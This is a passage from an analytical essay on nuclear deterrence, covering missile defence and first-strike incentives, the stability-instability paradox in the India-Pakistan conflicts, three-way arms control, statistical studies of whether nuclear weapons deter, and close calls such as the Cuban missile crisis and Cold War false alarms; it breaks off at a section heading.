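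Suppose instead that a country can shoot down 80 warheads heading for its cities, and that its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 920 get through. If the country attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of the rival's warheads, only 100 remain to fire back, and 20 get through. The defence barely helps against a full attack, but it stops most of the retaliation if the country strikes first. In a crisis, the rival therefore has more reason to fear a first strike, and so more reason to fire early.

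The rival may also build more weapons. Before the defence existed, 100 of its warheads would have reached their targets after a first strike. To restore that number against 80 interceptors, it needs 180 to survive, which means owning 1,800, or 800 more than it has now. It could instead protect its existing force better, so that 18 per cent survived rather than 10 per cent. This would make a first strike less attractive without adding any weapons, but a government that doubts its ability to hide missiles may prefer to build more of them.

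Gavin writes that the idea of strategic stability arguably provided the intellectual basis for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two defended sites, later reduced to one. The United States withdrew in 2002 and deployed a small system, which it said was meant to defend against countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, later named Golden Dome. It might never be able to stop a full Russian attack, but Chinese planners have more reason to worry, because far fewer Chinese warheads would survive a first strike.

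### Does nuclear stability make smaller wars safer?

If both sides are sure that nobody will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel free to fight smaller ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this possibility in a 1965 essay, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. Snyder also recognized that fear of gradual escalation might instead discourage small wars.

Robert Jervis accepted the logic but thought its effect was limited. Secure arsenals make it irrational to choose all-out war, but they cannot guarantee that a small war stays small. Suppose that a limited war would gain a country 5 and that an all-out nuclear war is worth −90. The limited war is worth fighting only if the chance of escalation is below 5/95, or about 5 per cent. On Jervis's view, the paradox should be strong only where leaders think they can keep the risk below a threshold like this.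 Soviet leaders apparently did not think they could in Europe, where they never tested the paradox by invading.

The United States was relying on that remaining risk. In July 1961, while he was writing about arms control, Schelling sent President Kennedy a paper on Berlin. He recommended that if the United States used nuclear weapons there, its main aim should be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", with the destruction of targets incidental. Gavin points out that this fits badly with the search for stability. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later said that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and eventually someone would decide to strike first on a large scale.

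Wilson attributes Schelling's confidence to his Keynesian training, which led him to expect a stable system to survive a shock. But if Soviet leaders had been equally confident, the shock would not have frightened them. A threat to lose control works only if control might really be lost, so complete stability would have removed much of the protection that the nuclear threat gave Berlin.

### Kargil and the fighting of May 2025

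India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following winter, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions around Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May 1999 and spent about two months driving them back, using artillery and aircraft. India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. Around a thousand soldiers died, by the two governments' counts. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed under American pressure to withdraw.

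The best comparison is with 1965, before either country had the bomb. Pakistan sent fighters into Indian-held Kashmir that year too, and India responded by invading Pakistan itself. India held back in 1999 for several reasons, including a wish for foreign support and probably a fear of nuclear war. Pakistani planners seem to have counted on such fear when they took the risk.

This looks like the paradox, except that the nuclear balance was not stable. Both arsenals were small and new, and neither country could be sure its weapons would survive an attack. The political scientist Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that Pakistan was exploiting instability. As the weaker side in a conventional war, it needed India to fear that a larger war would turn nuclear. If both governments had been certain it would not, India could have used its stronger army more freely.

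By 2025 India seemed more willing to take that risk. That April, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militants were using, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides then attacked with drones and missiles. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

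Indian reprisals had been growing for years, from ground raids near the dividing line in 2016 to an air strike inside Pakistan in 2019. Both countries' arsenals had grown too. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) reports estimates of about 190 warheads for India now and 170 for Pakistan. Under Snyder's argument, we would expect conventional attacks to grow as arsenals became larger and better protected. But Indian leaders may instead have learned from the earlier reprisals that Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons, or they may have had better missiles and faced more domestic pressure to use them.

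The ceasefire after four days gives Jervis some support, though American diplomacy and each government's ability to claim success may also explain it. Kargil and the May 2025 conflict show that countries with nuclear weapons can still go to war with each other. Estimating how often the weapons encourage war would require statistics on many disputes.

In a future crisis, either side could misjudge how much fighting the other will tolerate. India may also now keep a few weapons at higher readiness. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* reports SIPRI's estimate that India had 12 warheads mounted on missiles. Higher readiness might deter an attack, but it would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

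### Three large nuclear powers

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China.

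China has about 620 warheads, while The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* puts the American and Russian military stockpiles at 3,700 to 4,400 each. China would have to accept a large disadvantage if all three froze their forces now, but could build thousands more warheads if all three accepted the same limit at current American levels.

Equality is also harder to define among three countries. Two rivals can match each other, but three countries cannot each match the other two combined. If *A* = *B* + *C*, *B* = *A* + *C* and *C* = *A* + *B*, adding the equations shows that the total must be twice itself, so all three forces must be zero. If all three governments insist on matching their rivals combined, no level of forces above zero will satisfy them all.

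A country that wants only a secure second strike can avoid this problem. It needs enough surviving weapons to retaliate, whether one rival attacks or two, and a submarine that neither can find is safe from both. But the United States also aims at enemy forces. China has finished or nearly finished about 350 new missile silos, and attacking each with two warheads would take 700. If the United States added these to the force it keeps for Russia, Russian planners would see 700 more warheads that could be aimed at them.

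A third power also makes warnings of an attack harder to interpret. American land-based missiles fired at China would fly over Russia, where officers would have only minutes to decide who the target was. Schelling compared two governments that must also guard against a third to two armed watchmen in the same dark building. Each has to be ready for a burglar, so each is less willing to slow his reactions for the other's sake. The watchmen would still be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot, and so would the governments.

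The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no arms limits or steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). One hopeful sign was that President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control. But the three countries have held a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without producing any reductions.

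Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the five countries to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles. Now that New START has expired, adding warheads would be the fastest way to expand. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and many of them could carry up to three. But putting more warheads on each missile would also give an enemy more reason to attack the silos first.

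## Do the data show that nuclear weapons deter?

Successful deterrence leaves almost no evidence, because the attack it prevents never happens. If Soviet leaders left West Germany alone because they feared nuclear war, the record would look much the same as if they had never wanted to invade. Asking them would not settle the matter, because a leader who held back out of fear has a strong interest in denying it afterwards (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

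Failures of deterrence are easier to find, since they usually end in a crisis or a war. But data on crises have the same kind of selection effect as the studies of reputation, because governments choose which threats to make and which to challenge partly by guessing how their opponents will respond. A threat that prevents many attacks can therefore look useless in the statistics.

### Why firm commitments can seem to fail

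The political scientist James Fearon explains how this happens in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). Suppose 100 governments are each thinking of threatening a nuclear power's ally. Eighty are opportunists, who will back down if the nuclear power threatens to fight. The other twenty are determined, and once they have challenged the ally they will attack whatever the nuclear power says. The table shows what might happen if the nuclear power's commitment to the ally is doubtful, and if it is firm.

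| | Doubtful commitment | Firm commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists who challenge | 80 | 5 |
| Determined governments that challenge | 20 | 10 |
| Defender's threats that work | 80 of 100 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 10 |

The firm commitment halves the number of attacks. But a researcher who studies only crises will see the defender's threats fail twice as often as they work, because the commitment deterred the opportunists before a crisis began. General deterrence has become stronger, so immediate deterrence is tested only in the hardest cases.

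The argument assumes that opportunists lose something if they issue a challenge and then back down, usually their standing with the public or political elite at home. Otherwise they would challenge firm commitments too, to see what happened.

Fearon illustrates it with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, after American diplomats had indicated that the United States would not object. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean. It was far from clear that he would fight, but Germany accepted arbitration. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought there was about an even chance that Russia would go to war for Serbia, and supported Austria's ultimatum to Serbia anyway. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed it meant to fight but went ahead. The more believable threat failed because Germany had already taken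 the risk of war with Russia into account when it supported the ultimatum.

Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) also treat the outbreak of a crisis as a failure of general deterrence. They add that the early stages may be the most volatile, because neither side yet knows where the other's red lines are.

### Threats on behalf of allies

The first large statistical debate was about extended deterrence. *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases since 1900 in which one country threatened another and a third threatened to defend the victim. Huth and Russett later revised the list to 58 cases since 1885, and counted the defender's threat as successful in 34 of them, or 59 per cent.

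In the original study, deterrence succeeded more often when the defender and the ally had close economic and political ties, and when the defender had enough forces near the scene. Nuclear weapons had no systematic effect, nor did formal alliances, the overall military balance or the defender's record in earlier crises.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1990) went through the same cases in *Deterrence* and reached a very different result. They argued that many were not tests of deterrence, since there was little evidence that the challenger had meant to attack or that the defender had meant to fight. They accepted only ten cases and found at most two successes.

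Much of the difference comes from how researchers decide what each threat was meant to prevent. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, for example, the Soviet Union cut the roads to West Berlin but did not attack the city. Huth and Russett counted this as a success for deterrence, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who wrote a pioneering set of case studies in 1974, counted it as a failure. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France helped persuade Hitler not to invade Czechoslovakia, but they also gave him part of it. Huth and Russett called this a failure, while Lebow and Stein at first called it a partial success. Different researchers have counted the 1958 Quemoy crisis as a success, counted it as a failure, or left it out as too mild.

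Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein's stricter standard also produced the low success rate they found. They kept only the cases in which both sides seemed serious, which removed most of the opportunists. Anyone who removed the opportunists from the table above would conclude that threats never work.

He adds that a challenger may want concessions rather than a war. When Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, Britain sent troops to defend it. Lebow and Stein thought the Iraqi threat was probably a bluff. Even so, Kuwait might have made concessions if Britain had stayed away, in which case the British threat achieved something. This is reasonable, but it makes success easy to claim, because a researcher can nearly always imagine a concession that might have happened. To show that one was likely, the researcher would need records of what the challenger and the ally were prepared to accept.

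Later researchers tried to improve the coding. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* introduced a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and treated compromise as a third possible outcome. *Practicing Coercion* instead examined which conditions were necessary or sufficient for a threat to work, and found that Lebow and Stein's own data supported deterrence theory better than the data compiled by the theory's defenders. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett analysed 97 confrontations between great powers from 1816 to 1984 and also found considerable support for the theory.

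Signorino and Tarar (2006) took two earlier datasets and fitted a model in which each side anticipates the other's move. The chance of war did not always rise or fall steadily as one factor changed, though most earlier studies had assumed it would. For instance, a stronger defender may both discourage attacks and change which issues challengers raise.

### Did the defender's nuclear weapons matter?

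Huth and Russett's finding that nuclear weapons had no systematic effect is weaker than it sounds. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) re-examines a later version of their analysis, which estimated that nuclear weapons raised the log odds of success by 1.36, with a standard error of 1.00. The best guess is therefore that nuclear weapons multiplied the odds by about four, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds to multiplying them by 28. The data were too thin to support much of a conclusion either way, since the defender had nuclear weapons in only 15 of the 58 cases.

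In a simple count of the cases after 1945, threats succeeded in 12 of the 15 in which the defender had nuclear weapons, but in only two of the nine in which it did not.

Fearon doubts that nuclear threats persuaded many challengers to back down during these crises. He finds at most two cases where one might have, over Berlin and over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. He thinks challengers instead avoided issues they knew a nuclear power would fight for. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the country it was protecting, compared with five of the nine non-nuclear defenders. Belize, which Britain defended against Guatemala's claims twice in the 1970s, is typical of the minor interests that countries were willing to test.

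On this account, the 80 per cent success rate is indirect evidence that nuclear weapons discourage serious challenges. But the nuclear defenders were also great powers, while most of the others were countries such as Portugal, Greece and Spain. Great powers' threats were already very effective before 1945. In Fearon's list of cases in which a minor power challenged a great power's ally, the great power's threat worked all 11 times before nuclear weapons existed and seven out of nine times afterwards. The list therefore provides no evidence that nuclear weapons made great powers better at protecting their allies against minor powers, though there was little room for improvement.

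Fearon also tested his argument more directly. By his reasoning, a defender's threats in a crisis should fail more often if the challenger can see beforehand that the defender is likely to fight. Features that correlate with fighting should therefore also correlate with failed threats. The table gives the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.

| Link between defender and ally | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 cases) | Correlation with the threat succeeding (58 cases) |
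|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographical closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Arms transfers | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The signs reverse for three of the four, as Fearon predicted. But with so few cases, correlations as small as those in the last column often arise by chance. The result for alliances is firmer, because threats on behalf of formal allies were significantly less likely to work once he had controlled for other factors. Alliances may still prevent many challenges that never enter the data, so this result doesn't show that they invite attack.

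### Case studies against statistics

Lebow and Stein concluded more broadly from their reading of history that leaders with strong reasons to challenge an opponent often ignored or misread its threats, and that rational deterrence theory had little empirical support. George, Smoke, Robert Jervis and others had also used detailed studies of crises to argue that the theory left out too much.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the theory in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), objecting that their opponents had chosen cases in a way that made deterrence look bad. Suppose that threats discourage 950 out of 1,000 possible challenges, and that 25 of the remaining 50 lead to war. A historian who studies only the 50 crises, however carefully, will find that deterrence failed half the time, although only 2.5 per cent of the possible challenges ended in war.

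They also distrusted leaders' accounts of their own reasoning. In their view, the theory predicts behaviour and need not describe how leaders think. They disagreed with each other about whether leaders really weigh costs and probabilities, but both thought the theory could hold either way. They still valued case studies for suggesting which factors to examine.

Their criticism of the case selection is convincing, and it applies to any attempt to use crises alone to estimate how often deterrence works. But showing that a test is biased does not show that the theory would pass a fair one. Ignoring all evidence about leaders' thinking is also risky. If a government attacked without considering the defender's threat, the outcome might still match the theory's prediction by chance, and records of the government's discussions would be the best way to discover this.

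A fairer test would include countries that never had a crisis. Achen and Snidal recognised that this creates the opposite problem, because many pairs of countries have no reason to fight. In their example, sharing a superpower ally appears to reduce the chance of war between two countries by 10 per cent. If half the pairs in the data were never hostile, the alliance can only have made a difference in the other half, where the true reduction is 20 per cent.

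### War between countries that both have the bomb

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tested whether nuclear weapons prevent war, using hundreds of thousands of observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. He found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that the odds of war fell steeply when both had them.

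According to Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, such results suggested that two nuclear-armed countries were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An effect that large should have aroused suspicion, because no historical record is long enough to support it.

The number comes from a technical problem called separation. Rauchhaus's data contained no wars between two nuclear-armed countries. A standard logistic regression estimates the logarithm of the odds of war, and if a group never has a war, the best-fitting estimate is minus infinity. In practice, the software stops at a finite value. If it stops at −14.8, the odds appear to be e^14.8, or about 2.7 million, times lower. The reported margin of error can also be far too small, which makes the result look certain.

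Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller first described the error in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted scientific results* (2013). When they used methods meant for such data, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and were neither more nor less prone to minor conflict.

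*Separation and Rare Events* uses Rauchhaus's data to show how one common correction can itself go wrong. In a simple comparison, the correction is equivalent to adding half an observation to each combination of war or peace and nuclear or other pair. Suppose there were no wars in 800 yearly observations of nuclear pairs and 100 wars in 500,000 yearly observations of other pairs. The adjusted rate of war is 0.5/801, or about 0.06 per cent a year, for the nuclear pairs and 100.5/500,001, or about 0.02 per cent, for the others. The correction makes the nuclear pairs appear about three times as likely to fight, although none of them fought.

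With any method, the main difficulty is estimating how often these countries would have fought without nuclear weapons. The next table shows an example calculation with invented figures.

| Yearly observations of nuclear pairs | Chance of war each year without the bomb | Expected wars | Chance of no wars | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.02% | 0.16 | 85% | 99% |
| 800 | 1% | 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
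| 200 | 1% | 2 | 13% | 40% |

We would expect no wars between nuclear-armed countries if they were like any other pair, but their absence would be very surprising without some special cause if they were all bitter rivals. The last row is closer to the truth, because many of the pairs are friendly. Britain and France, for example, would probably not have fought since 1945 even without nuclear weapons. Once we set such pairs aside, the peaceful record is encouraging but could easily be luck.

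In the last column, the Kargil conflict of 1999 counts as a war. Its death toll was close to the 1,000 that researchers usually require for a war, so whether nuclear-armed countries have ever fought one against each other depends on a small difference in the count.

Even the 200 observations overstate the evidence, because one peaceful year in a rivalry makes the next more likely. The observations come from a few long rivalries, such as those between the United States and the Soviet Union or between India and Pakistan. Including friendly pairs exaggerates the bomb's effect, but comparing nuclear pairs with ordinary ones may hide some of it, because countries build the bomb partly because they have dangerous enemies.

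Bell and Miller were right to reject the enormous estimate, but their own statistics cannot distinguish a large effect of nuclear weapons from no effect.

### How long must a long peace last?

No great powers have fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and many people credit nuclear weapons. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether this lull was unusual enough to need an explanation. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), he examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

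Of the largest quarter of these wars, 19 began between 1823 and 1939 and only five between 1940 and 2003. This drop could be due to chance. Big wars have always come in clusters, with long gaps between them. If they had started at random at a constant average rate, we would expect eight or nine in the later period, with about a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer.

Clauset's own models also allowed for the enormous variation in the size of wars. They could produce both the violence of 1914–1945 and the quiet that followed without any change in the underlying risk. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

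Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård disagreed in 2020. They modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found evidence that wars became less deadly, most likely from 1950. Nuclear weapons could explain that timing, but so could several other factors, including the post-war American alliances, the United Nations and the memory of two world wars.

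Clauset did not conclude that the peace was an accident. His test can easily miss a real change, because it needs more than a century of further peace to detect one. It is also a poor test of nuclear deterrence in particular, because it counts wars between countries without nuclear weapons, such as the Iran-Iraq War. His calculation does show that the length of the peace alone is weak evidence of such a change.

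### Smaller conflicts

Smaller conflicts are much more common than wars, so statistics on them should be more informative, but the findings still disagree. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* presented its results as support for the stability-instability paradox, since nuclear weapons seemed to prevent wars while allowing smaller conflicts. Bell and Miller found no increase in smaller conflicts between two nuclear-armed countries.

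Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between two countries when only one of them had nuclear weapons. One possible explanation is that the weapons protect a weak country when it provokes a stronger one. Bell and Miller thought it more likely that countries acquire wider interests once they have nuclear weapons, and so get into more disputes.

In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), Kyungwon Suh questioned whether this effect exists. Suh objected that Bell and Miller had included every pair of countries in the world and had not allowed enough for lasting differences between them. The United States, for instance, would have been in many disputes with or without the bomb. With other methods, the emboldening effect became much less reliable, but nuclear-armed countries were still less likely to be the target of military disputes. The latter finding is some of the better statistical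 evidence that nuclear weapons deter, though countries may pick fewer fights with nuclear powers because those powers are strong in other ways.

In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), Kyle Atwell and David Logan suggest that researchers have been counting the wrong kind of conflict. They added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data on direct clashes, and found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were significantly more likely than other pairs to fight indirectly. The result makes sense, because a government that arms a rival's enemies can hurt the rival with less risk of a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union and the United States were competing all over the world and had the money to support proxies, so they might have done so without nuclear weapons.

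These studies mostly measure whether countries have nuclear weapons, but the paradox depends on whether the weapons would survive an attack. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, builds a model in which the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. In the model, an unstable nuclear balance makes conventional war much less likely, because a small war could easily become nuclear. This would give the paradox a firmer logical basis, and it suggests that researchers should compare secure arsenals with vulnerable ones, because the opposite effects may cancel out if they group the two together.

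### Does the larger arsenal win?

Matthew Kroenig argued that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. In a contest of brinkmanship, he reasoned, a country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. If superiority changed the value of war in the earlier example from −90 to −60, the critical risk would rise from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the superior side could hold out a little longer.

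In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Kroenig tested whether having more warheads helps a state prevail in a crisis, using 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises up to 2001. The side with more warheads achieved its goals in 14 of the 26 pairs, and the side with fewer did so in four.

The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, which reached the opposite conclusion. They used Sechser's dataset from *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which covers 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Threats from countries with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and threats from countries without them about 32 per cent. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons give no clear advantage in compellence, because a threat to use them over a limited demand is hard to believe. They did not interpret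 the lower success rate as showing that nuclear weapons make threats weaker.

The two sides disagree partly because they counted different things. Kroenig included only crises in which both countries had nuclear weapons, and a country could win one by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change, and most of their cases involved at least one country without nuclear weapons. Both findings could be right if nuclear superiority helps a country resist pressure but doesn't help it take anything.

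Kroenig's result also rests on very few events. If each of the 18 victories had been equally likely to go to either side, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. If two more victories had gone to the side with fewer warheads, the split would be 12 to 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 24 per cent of the time.

How researchers classify a single crisis therefore matters a great deal. In the Suez crisis of 1956, for example, the Soviet Union threatened Britain, which withdrew from Egypt. Britain had fewer nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but its American ally had far more, so the case supports Kroenig only if American weapons do not count. Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* defends leaving them out because the United States was also pressing Britain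 to withdraw. That seems correct, but American pressure also explains the British retreat better than the number of Soviet warheads does.

In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues also found that Kroenig had entered each pair twice, once from each side, so 26 contests counted as 52 pieces of evidence. After they corrected for this, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant. Another problem was that the countries with larger arsenals differed from their opponents in so many other ways that there were few similar cases to compare. The superior side was often the United States, which had other advantages too.

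They found that having an assured second-strike capability was consistently associated with winning. This fits the nuclear revolution thesis, which holds that extra weapons add little once enough can survive a first strike. But the finding comes from the same 26 pairs, and the countries with the most secure forces were also powerful in other ways, so it deserves some of the same caution.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's percentages are also hard to interpret because of selection effects. If a nuclear-armed country usually gets its way without an explicit threat, it will threaten only unusually stubborn opponents, and many of those threats will fail. The success rate could therefore be low even if nuclear blackmail works. But supporting that claim requires evidence that governments quietly gave way because of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the historical cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book provide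 little.

### Which attacks do nuclear weapons prevent?

The answer depends on the kind of attack. Nobody has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed country or destroy its cities, but nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller attacks on these countries' territory. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Neither attack threatened to destroy the state, as we would expect if the attackers were keeping their attacks too limited to make nuclear retaliation likely. Suh's finding that nuclear powers are targeted less often is also consistent with deterrence. It is reasonable to believe that nuclear weapons deter all-out attacks on the homeland, mainly because the threat to retaliate is so credible. The statistics fit that belief but add only a little support for it.

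Nuclear-armed defenders have had an impressive success rate in deterring attacks on their allies since 1945, but great powers did just as well before nuclear weapons existed. Challenges that never came would be more important evidence, above all in Western Europe. But nuclear weapons and large American garrisons were both present there, and the Soviet Union may not have wanted to invade anyway, so no dataset can separate the effects of these three factors.

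Nuclear weapons have not ended lesser conflict, and it is uncertain whether they increase it. The case that they do is stronger for proxy wars than for direct clashes, though it depends heavily on evidence from the Cold War.

The evidence that nuclear weapons help countries extract concessions is the weakest. A larger arsenal may have helped some governments to stand firm, but if the bomb were good for extracting concessions, the data on 210 threats should show at least a modest advantage for the countries that had it, and they don't. Schelling expected compellence to be harder than deterrence, and the data support him on that more clearly than they support any estimate of how many wars nuclear weapons have prevented.

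## How much did the absence of nuclear war owe to luck?

Statistics on wars count a crisis that came within minutes of war the same as one that ended safely. The difference matters for deterrence theory, which credits peace to leaders' fear of retaliation, because that fear cannot prevent a war that starts without their consent. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders wanted to avoid war, but several events that neither had ordered could have started one.

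### The Cuban missile crisis

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow the year before, and to offset the American lead in long-range weapons. The Soviet Union secretly sent 41,902 soldiers, 36 medium-range missiles and 24 launchers, according to the Nuclear Museum.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb them and then invade. Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying more. On 26 October he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and the next day he demanded that it also remove its missiles from Turkey. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet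 ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles in Turkey within months, as long as the arrangement stayed secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

Kristensen and Norris estimate in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the United States had some 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500. The Strategic Air Command spread its B-47s over about forty airfields and kept many B-52s in the air, according to a US Department of Defense history.

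### What Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control

The most dangerous day was 27 October. Without asking Moscow, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier to bomb the missile battery responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back.

Another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, got lost that day on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over eastern Siberia, where Soviet fighters chased him. The Air Force did not tell Kennedy or McNamara until he had been missing over Soviet territory for an hour and a quarter, according to the National Security Archive (2008). HistoryNet reports that the two American fighters that took off to guide him home carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of the alert. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

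Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes how extreme heat and equipment breakdowns had made conditions aboard much worse. One submarine, B-59, surfaced at night to recharge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights and fired cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

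This version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and told it to the National Security Archive in 2012. Others aboard B-59 also described an order to use the torpedo, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. In his only public account, in 1997, Arkhipov mentioned neither the order nor his own part, and said only that a captain who dived at that moment would have assumed he was at war. The evidence that Savitsky was confused and alarmed is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly what he ordered.

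The Soviet force in Cuba also had 98 warheads for short-range weapons, mostly cruise missiles meant to stop an invasion. American intelligence didn't detect any of them. The Soviet defence minister had drafted an order allowing local commanders to use them if an attack cut them off from Moscow, but he never signed it. A general who helped plan the deployment later said that the minister had given permission orally. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its orders. The National Security Archive (2013) concludes that Soviet troops would very probably have fired these weapons at an American landing anyway. Other historians give more weight to the lack of formal authority and to the storage of the warheads apart from the missiles. But the troops were physically able to use the weapons, and they might have disobeyed Moscow once American soldiers were coming ashore.

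### Did deterrence work?

Kennedy had roughly ten times as many usable weapons as Khrushchev and still chose the blockade over an attack. He seems to have thought that even a few Soviet warheads on American cities would be too many. Khrushchev gave up the missiles rather than fight, and both men made concessions to end the crisis. Deterrence theory predicts that frightened leaders will behave this way.

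But deterrence had not stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles, and it could not make Kennedy afraid of short-range warheads he did not know about. Those warheads made invading Cuba much more dangerous than American officials expected, and the Joint Chiefs were still recommending an invasion on 27 October. If Kennedy had taken their advice, the United States might have begun a nuclear war while believing it was starting a conventional one.

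The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Fear of nuclear war explains why Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to stop, but not why a signalling officer was on Savitsky's stairway. In Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, such dangers are useful because they press leaders to settle, but neither leader knew what was happening on B-59.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed an exercise scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars and established within minutes that no missiles were coming.

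On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put 2s in place of zeros in the count of attacking missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 missiles and was about to wake Carter when another call cancelled the warning. Gates dated this to 1979, but the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning Washington time, so the call more likely came in June 1980.

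The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds made a new satellite system report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He doubted that an attack would begin with so few missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. Popular accounts credit him with saving the world, but sceptics reply that his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and would probably have waited for radar confirmation.

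Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert in response. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet bloc intelligence knew it was watching an exercise and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. There is good evidence for the alert but little that Soviet leaders considered striking first.

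### Accidents, decisions and organisations

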